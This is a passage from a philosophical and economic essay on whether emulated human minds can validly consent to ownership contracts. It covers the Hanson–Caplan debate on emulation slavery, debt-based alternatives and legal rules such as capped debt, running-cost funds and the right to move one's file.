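All three counts are accurate, but only the last is a fair guide to what people think of Contract A. The 100,000 instances of one mind all remember the same decision, so counting them separately counts that decision 100,000 times. If the operator had copied the refusers as many times as the accepters, there would be 99 million instances that remembered saying no.

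Finding the ten also costs very little. At 1,200 each, starting 1,000 minds to ask them costs 1.2 million, a tenth of one per cent of the 1.2 billion it costs to start a million instances. Even if only one mind in 100,000 would accept, an operator with that many files could ask them all for 120 million, a tenth of what it will spend on copies. Unless the terms are so bad that nobody would take them, an operator can usually afford to keep asking until somebody does. The fact that everyone in a workforce agreed is therefore very weak evidence that the terms are good.

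The search also finds people who accept by mistake. Suppose that five of the 1,000 would accept Contract A however long they thought about it. The operator explains the contract so carefully that only one in 200 of the other 995 signs because of a misunderstanding or a bad mood. That adds about five signatures, so about half of the accepters didn't really mean it. Once the operator has copied them, about 500,000 instances are working under Contract A because of a mistake. The same error rate would be excellent in a hospital, where most patients who sign a consent form do want the operation, but it does much more damage when hardly anyone wants the contract.

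None of this shows that any particular accepter failed to consent. Few people would spend a winter at an Antarctic research station, but we don't doubt the consent of those who do. If one of the ten understood Contract A and wanted it, the decision was hers, whatever the other 990 said.

Bostrom and Shulman's worry remains even if all ten meant it. Consent usually protects others besides the person who gives it, because an employer has to improve an offer that nearly everyone rejects. An operator that needed 100 accountants from these 1,000 minds, and couldn't copy anyone, would have to improve Contract A until one in ten accepted. With copying, it needs only one mind to accept, so the refusals give it no reason to improve the contract.

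The million instances have a weaker complaint than Ines Two in one respect, because no original stays free while they work. Each of the ten could expect to live under the contract whichever instance she turned out to be. But agreeing to be run doesn't mean agreeing to be run 100,000 times, and she hasn't agreed to that number unless the operator told her what it was. The number matters because an accountant competing with 99,999 exact copies of herself will find it harder to get another job, and the copies can't all return to the same marriage.

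The instances also diverge after they are copied. If there are a million and one in a thousand wants to leave by the fifth year, the operator is holding 1,000 people against their will. The operator can hope that a single signer won't change her mind, but with a million instances it can be nearly certain from the start that some will.

An operator could also rerun one person until she agrees. Suppose Ines is still in storage, and the company wakes her and offers her Contract A. Each time she refuses, the company stops her, restarts the same saved state, and words the offer slightly differently or asks her after lunch instead of before. On the thousandth attempt she says yes, and the company keeps that instance. It has not lied to her or altered her file. She remembers making up her mind once, calmly, after a fair explanation.

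In this case the refusals do count against her consent. The 990 strangers may have refused because they wanted different things from life, but the other 999 instances of Ines started out with exactly the same wants as her. Their answers suggest that hers depended more on the wording or the hour than on anything she cares about. She would surely want to know this before giving up the right to leave, so if the company hides it, her consent isn't properly informed. If the company tells her and she still says yes, her answer is much better evidence that she means it, provided the company hasn't also repeated that conversation with a thousand instances.

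## Whether ownership is the only way the mind would be run, and what the law should do

The case for holding Ines to Contract A depends on the claim that no operator would have run her without owning her. Hanson and Bryan Caplan, who are economists and colleagues, argued over a similar claim in 2016, just after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Caplan objected that nearly all the emulations in the book would in effect be slaves. Hanson thought that owning them would rarely be worth the trouble.

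### Four packages of control

In *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, so one owner may hold all of them or only some. He describes four packages of these rights, which the table applies to Ines.

| Package | Who directs the work | Who gets the earnings | Ines's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner, usually with threats of pain | The owner | Contract A, with the company dictating every task |
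| Mixed control | The owner chooses the job, and the worker decides many details | The owner, apart from a share left to the worker | Contract A with a bonus |
| Debt | The worker | The worker, after loan payments | Contract B |
| Ransom | The worker, once someone has bought the rights back | The worker, often after repaying whoever paid | Her sister buys her out |

Hanson thinks full control suits work like rowing a galley or picking cotton. Slave owners gave more freedom to people whose jobs needed care or judgement, or who could easily escape or do damage. In southern US cities, enslaved people commonly paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of what they earned. Hanson expects most jobs in an emulation economy to be complex, and concludes that "debt should be good enough". He concedes that full control would probably suit some jobs. If the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive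 emulation could fill all of those jobs.

Hanson gets some of the history wrong. He puts slaves at about a tenth of the population of the US South, but *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) gives figures from 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that failed credit markets might explain why owners did not turn their slaves into debtors. Hansen replies that the credit markets for buying slaves were well developed. But those lenders were financing buyers, not enslaved people who wanted to buy their freedom. Similarly, if the law treats Ines as property, a bank may lend to a company that wants to buy her and never consider lending to her.

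### Caplan's case for owning

Caplan argues that selfish owners reward workers instead of threatening them only because they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying removes that reason, because an operator can start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and then require every later copy to match the result. Early operators can also choose to copy docile people, who need fewer threats. Caplan doubts that most humans would see emulations as human, so he doesn't expect the law to interfere. He isn't troubled by this because he doesn't think emulations would be conscious.

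Starting three dozen test copies of Ines would cost 43,200 units, which is far too much for one accountant but comes to less than half a unit each when spread over 100,000 instances. Caplan's method is therefore affordable for the large-scale operators who would use it.

The method works best when the later job resembles the test. The company could learn how fast Ines enters invoices, but it would learn much less about whether she will notice, in her eighth year, that a client's invoices look odd. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey adds that a human owner who checked on the workers once a day would see a typical fast emulation only about once every three or four years of the emulation's own life. He compares this to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner could appoint other emulations as overseers, but somebody would have to check on them too.

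Hanson makes a related point in *My Caplan Turing Test*, arguing that if owners care so much about docility, rebellion must be a frequent and large cost of owning people. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he never came across research suggesting that tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan did have one good counterexample, the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists, but according to *Caplan Debate Status*, he also accepted that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive.

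A commenter named Hesse Kassel made a better argument for Caplan's side: an owner can offer every reward an employer can, and can also make threats. But an owner's promises are less credible. If the company promises to free Ines after five good years, she has to trust it to do so, whereas under Contract B she can sue if it breaks a promise.

Caplan's most important point, from a later Econlib post (2016), is that a worker's credible threat to quit has a massive effect on how the gains are divided. Hanson mainly asks which arrangement gets the most out of a worker, while the company cares how much it will keep. Over ten years, Contract A pays the company 4,800 and Contract B pays it 1,500. Leaving interest aside, B would pay as well only if ownership cost the company 27.5 a month in worse work or the expense of watching Ines. Hanson would need to show that she loses more than a quarter of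 her value as an accountant when she can't leave, and his evidence doesn't show that.

His argument is stronger if wages fall as he expects. At a wage of 75 a month, the company would gain only 15 a month from owning Ines, and a modest drop in the quality of her work would cancel that gain.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* applies economic history to AI systems and argues that economies built on unfree labour grow more slowly and make less technological progress than free ones. That gives a government a reason to forbid ownership, but an individual owner has little reason to stop because other people bear most of the economic loss.

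### Whether a loan would do instead

If Caplan is right, the company would rather own Ines than lend to her, but it doesn't follow that it would leave her in storage if it couldn't own her. The more it makes by owning her, the more it could give up and still profit from running her.

Suppose the company starts a mind only if it expects 9 per cent a year on its 1,200, which is 9 a month. If a mind earns less than 9 a month above its running costs, the company won't start it under any contract, because even owning it for ever would return too little. If it earns more than 9, it can pay the interest on a loan and some of the principal each month, so it will eventually repay the loan. At a wage of 70, Ines would have 10 a month to spare and would need almost 26 years to repay. That is a very long debt, but she would be free at the end of it, and the company would have earned its 9 per cent.

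Failures make this harder but don't change the result. Suppose the company starts ten minds and only three can work. To recover the full 12,000, it must charge each of the three 4,000. At 9 per cent, a mind with 40 a month to spare can repay that in about fifteen and a half years. Each would be paying for strangers' failures, which Hutcheson would have disliked. Still, whenever owning such a group would earn the company more than 9 per cent, the extra money is enough to release the group's members eventually.

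These sums assume that a mind works as well in debt as it does when owned, and that it keeps paying. Some minds might not. Ines, for example, could send a copy of herself abroad and ignore her lender. Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could deter this by refusing to lend to anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to a whole family of copies together. Ownership is therefore the only way to run a mind when operators can compel it to work but nobody can rely on it to repay. Some such minds may exist, but Ines probably isn't one of them, because she wants to work and has an accountant's reputation to protect.

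A loan also needs someone who can legally borrow. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares treating such systems as objects with giving them a fictional legal personhood. It lists as one advantage of personhood that a system could sign contracts, own property and appear in court. At present AI systems are the property of whoever owns or makes them, as the legal scholar interviewed in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) points out. If courts treated emulations the same way, nobody could safely lend to Ines, and ownership might be the only way to run her. But the law would be the cause, and a legislature could change it. The company also couldn't argue that Ines had consented to being owned, because an object can't agree to a contract.

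### LoadBear's terms

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of online fiction written as a user's guide from 2040, describes in some detail what an emulation might ask for instead. LoadBear had himself frozen in 2028, and a society scanned his brain nine years later. His copies now let anyone download and start his saved state for free, because they think having more copies makes it less likely that all of them will be deleted. Anyone who starts a copy has to respect four main terms.

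The first limits his instantiation debt, which is what he owes for being started and run. Without a limit, an operator could charge so much for electricity and hardware that the mind's work never reduced the debt. But the guide forbids only "unreasonable" debt and gives no figure. In the story, renting hardware to run him for a year costs about 7,000 dollars, so he could tell that an operator charging 30,000 was overcharging, provided that he could see what other people charge.

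The operator must also give him a reasonable chance to repay or release him, which rules out Contract A. But the guide lets operators run him as slowly as they like. Suppose the company lent Ines 1,200 at 9 per cent and then ran her at a fifth of normal speed. Her earnings would fall to 20 a month and her running costs to 12, leaving 8. The interest would still be 9 a month, so she would owe more each month even if she worked every hour she was awake. An honest operator wouldn't do this, but a law based on these terms would have to set a minimum speed or charge interest on the time she experiences rather than on calendar time.

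The ban on torture protects LoadBear from the methods that Caplan expects owners to use. Compliance is hard to check because, as Hanson noted in 1994, someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence. LoadBear's best protection is the fourth term, which gives him uncensored contact with at least one of seven outside bodies, including the government of Canada, a civil liberties group for emulations and a network run by his own copies. He can tell them what is happening to him, but the operator controls the connection and could cut it or impersonate whoever is at the other end.

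If an operator breaks the terms, LoadBear considers himself released and will probably try to move to another server. If he can't, he can stop cooperating, which hurts an operator who needs willing work. So the terms protect him best if Hanson is right about the kind of jobs emulations will do. The guide also warns operators that, depending on local law, running him in secret could lead to charges of kidnapping or murder. Even in the story, these protections don't always work. The copies know of 2,387 running instances and another 182 that stopped reporting, which they presume operators paused or deleted.

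The newly started LoadBear hasn't agreed to these terms himself. Earlier copies agreed on his behalf, as Ines did for Ines Two. But most of the terms restrict the operator, and an original who obtains protections for her copy is doing something much less troubling than signing away the copy's freedom. He does wake up in debt, though. If the operator no longer wants him, the guide recommends pausing him, storing the file, and at least not charging interest until he runs again.

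### Five rules compared

A legislature could write terms like these into law, or it could do much less. The table compares five rules on the assumption that emulations can own property and go to court.

| Rule | Which minds operators start | What a mind may do once running | Who would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the agreement | Minds that sign and earn enough to repay the cost | Whatever the owner allows | People who think the agreement is valid |
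| Refuse to enforce it, but allow the mind to run | Minds that operators trust to stay, or can stop from leaving | Leave, if it can get its file out | People who think it was coerced, and followers of Mill |
| Enforce only a capped debt, then release | Minds that can repay the cap | Choose its work, and keep what it earns after repaying | People who think ownership is exploitative |
| Require a fund for a minimum running time | Somewhat fewer, because each start ties up more money | Refuse any contract and look for another operator | People who think the agreement is coerced |
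| Forbid starting a mind on condition that it accepts ownership | Minds that operators will run for a loan, a wage or nothing | Work, borrow and leave | People who think giving existence gives no claim to own |

Rendall's worry about rights that people can waive applies to the first rule. A company with more files than machines would leave in storage any mind that would accept only a loan.

Refusing to enforce the agreement would help Ines less than it would help a human. A human could leave if no court would return them, but the company can keep Ines without a court because it holds her file and can switch off the machine. The rule would also have to give her a right to take a copy of her file to another operator. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights for AI systems: they would own their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and the computing resources they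 need to exist, and could no more give up these rights than a human can give up the right to bodily integrity. For Ines, owning the file matters most, since she can earn enough to rent the hardware. But if she could leave after a year owing nothing, the company would have recovered only 480 of its 1,200, and many companies would therefore not start her.

A capped debt deals with that problem, but its terms matter. If the law capped repayment at ten years, a mind with 10 a month to spare would repay 1,200 with no interest, so no lender would start it. A cap on the interest rate would let the same mind run and go free after almost 26 years. The legislature would also have to decide whether lenders may charge successful minds for the losses on those that fail. If they may not, lenders will avoid damaged files and unfamiliar trades.

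Suppose the law required a fund covering one year of running costs. The company would set aside 720 before starting Ines, on top of the 1,200. If she went to work, she would soon cover her own costs, and the company would get the 720 back, having lost about 65 in interest. If she refused its contract, the company could no longer stop her the same afternoon, and she would have a year to find another operator. The fund wouldn't prevent an operator from asking a thousand people in order to find ten who will accept ownership. It would add about 713,000 to the cost, which is little to someone planning to make a hundred thousand copies of each of the ten, but it would give each of the 990 who refused a year to find another operator.

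A rule forbidding companies to start a mind on condition that it accepts ownership may be the easiest to evade, although it looks the strictest. A company could say that it sets no conditions, and then choose only the files of people whose letters say they would be happy to be owned. Courts would therefore also have to refuse to enforce ownership. The rule must still allow loans, because if nobody could ask for repayment, only charities and relatives would start anyone. It would be much narrower than a ban on emulation. The post *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, on Meditations on Digital Minds, points out that prevention can be limited to certain kinds of digital mind, or to one place or period. If the rule applied in only one country, though, the company could send Ines's file abroad.

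A legislature can combine these rules, and the best combination seems to be an enforceable debt with a capped interest rate, a year's running costs set aside, and a right for the mind to move its file elsewhere. Operators could still make money by starting minds, but they could no longer keep one that had repaid them or threaten one they had just woken.

### The minds left in storage

Defenders of Contract A will correctly object that each of these protections makes it more expensive to start a mind, so some minds that an owner would have run will stay in storage. A mind that barely repays its loan may not be worth starting once the operator also has to set aside 720, and a mind that would stop paying as soon as it was free is not worth starting either.

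The loss is harder to judge than the objection implies. Where hardware is scarce, the combined rules would mostly change which minds are run, not how many. They might also increase the number of scans, because some people who would agree to a scan under a law that protected them would refuse if they expected to wake up as property. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

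Who is left unrun also matters. If the law stops Ines from selling her signature, nobody makes Ines Two. Ines loses her 1,000, the operator loses some profit, and clients may pay slightly more for accountants. They can all complain about those losses, but none of them has lost a life, and Ines Two never exists to complain of losing one.

A woman who had her brain scanned because she hoped to wake up is in a different position. She made plans, and may have paid fees and told her sister to expect a call. She can object to the law before she dies, and her sister can object afterwards. If the emulation would be her, the law has helped prevent her rescue. Even if it would be someone new, the law has blocked the last thing she tried to arrange.

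Someone who believes the emulation would be her also has the most to fear from ownership. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people who work on preserving bodies and brains whether emulation could be a genuine revival. Most of the answers were that it mostly or fully could. The survey also mentions the fear that the system running you will be controlled by somebody who doesn't have your interests in mind, and notes that this may worry people more if they believe the emulation would be them. Her belief makes staying in storage a loss to her, but it also means she would see herself, not a stranger, as the one the company owned.

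The law could ask a person, before she is scanned, to write down which operators may start her, the worst terms she would accept, and whether she would rather wait in storage than be owned. Many people would probably choose to wait. The difficult case is someone who writes that she wants to be run on any terms. A court could treat that as permission to start her but let the company claim only a debt from her, not ownership. She would then get what she most wanted, which was to be run, unless no company will start her for a debt.

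If none will, there may be other ways to run her. Hanson points out that emulations who become poor can run more slowly and stay free. Her sister might be unable to afford 60 a month but could run her at a tenth of normal speed for 6, if costs fall in proportion to speed. Someone would still have to find the money to start her, but waiting may make that easier. In notes to the LoadBear story, its author extrapolates past trends and estimates that the electricity for one year of an emulation's life would cost 160,000 dollars in 2030, 2,000 in 2040 and 220 in 2045. The figures are guesswork, but if costs fall at anything like that rate, a file that no lender wants this year may be cheap to run within a decade or two.

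Some people might still never be run because the law forbade the only offer they received. Their complaint is serious, and the legislature can't answer it by saying that ownership would have been bad for them, since they had considered that and still wanted the offer. It can only reply that letting companies own them would harm other people in storage, who could otherwise have had a loan.
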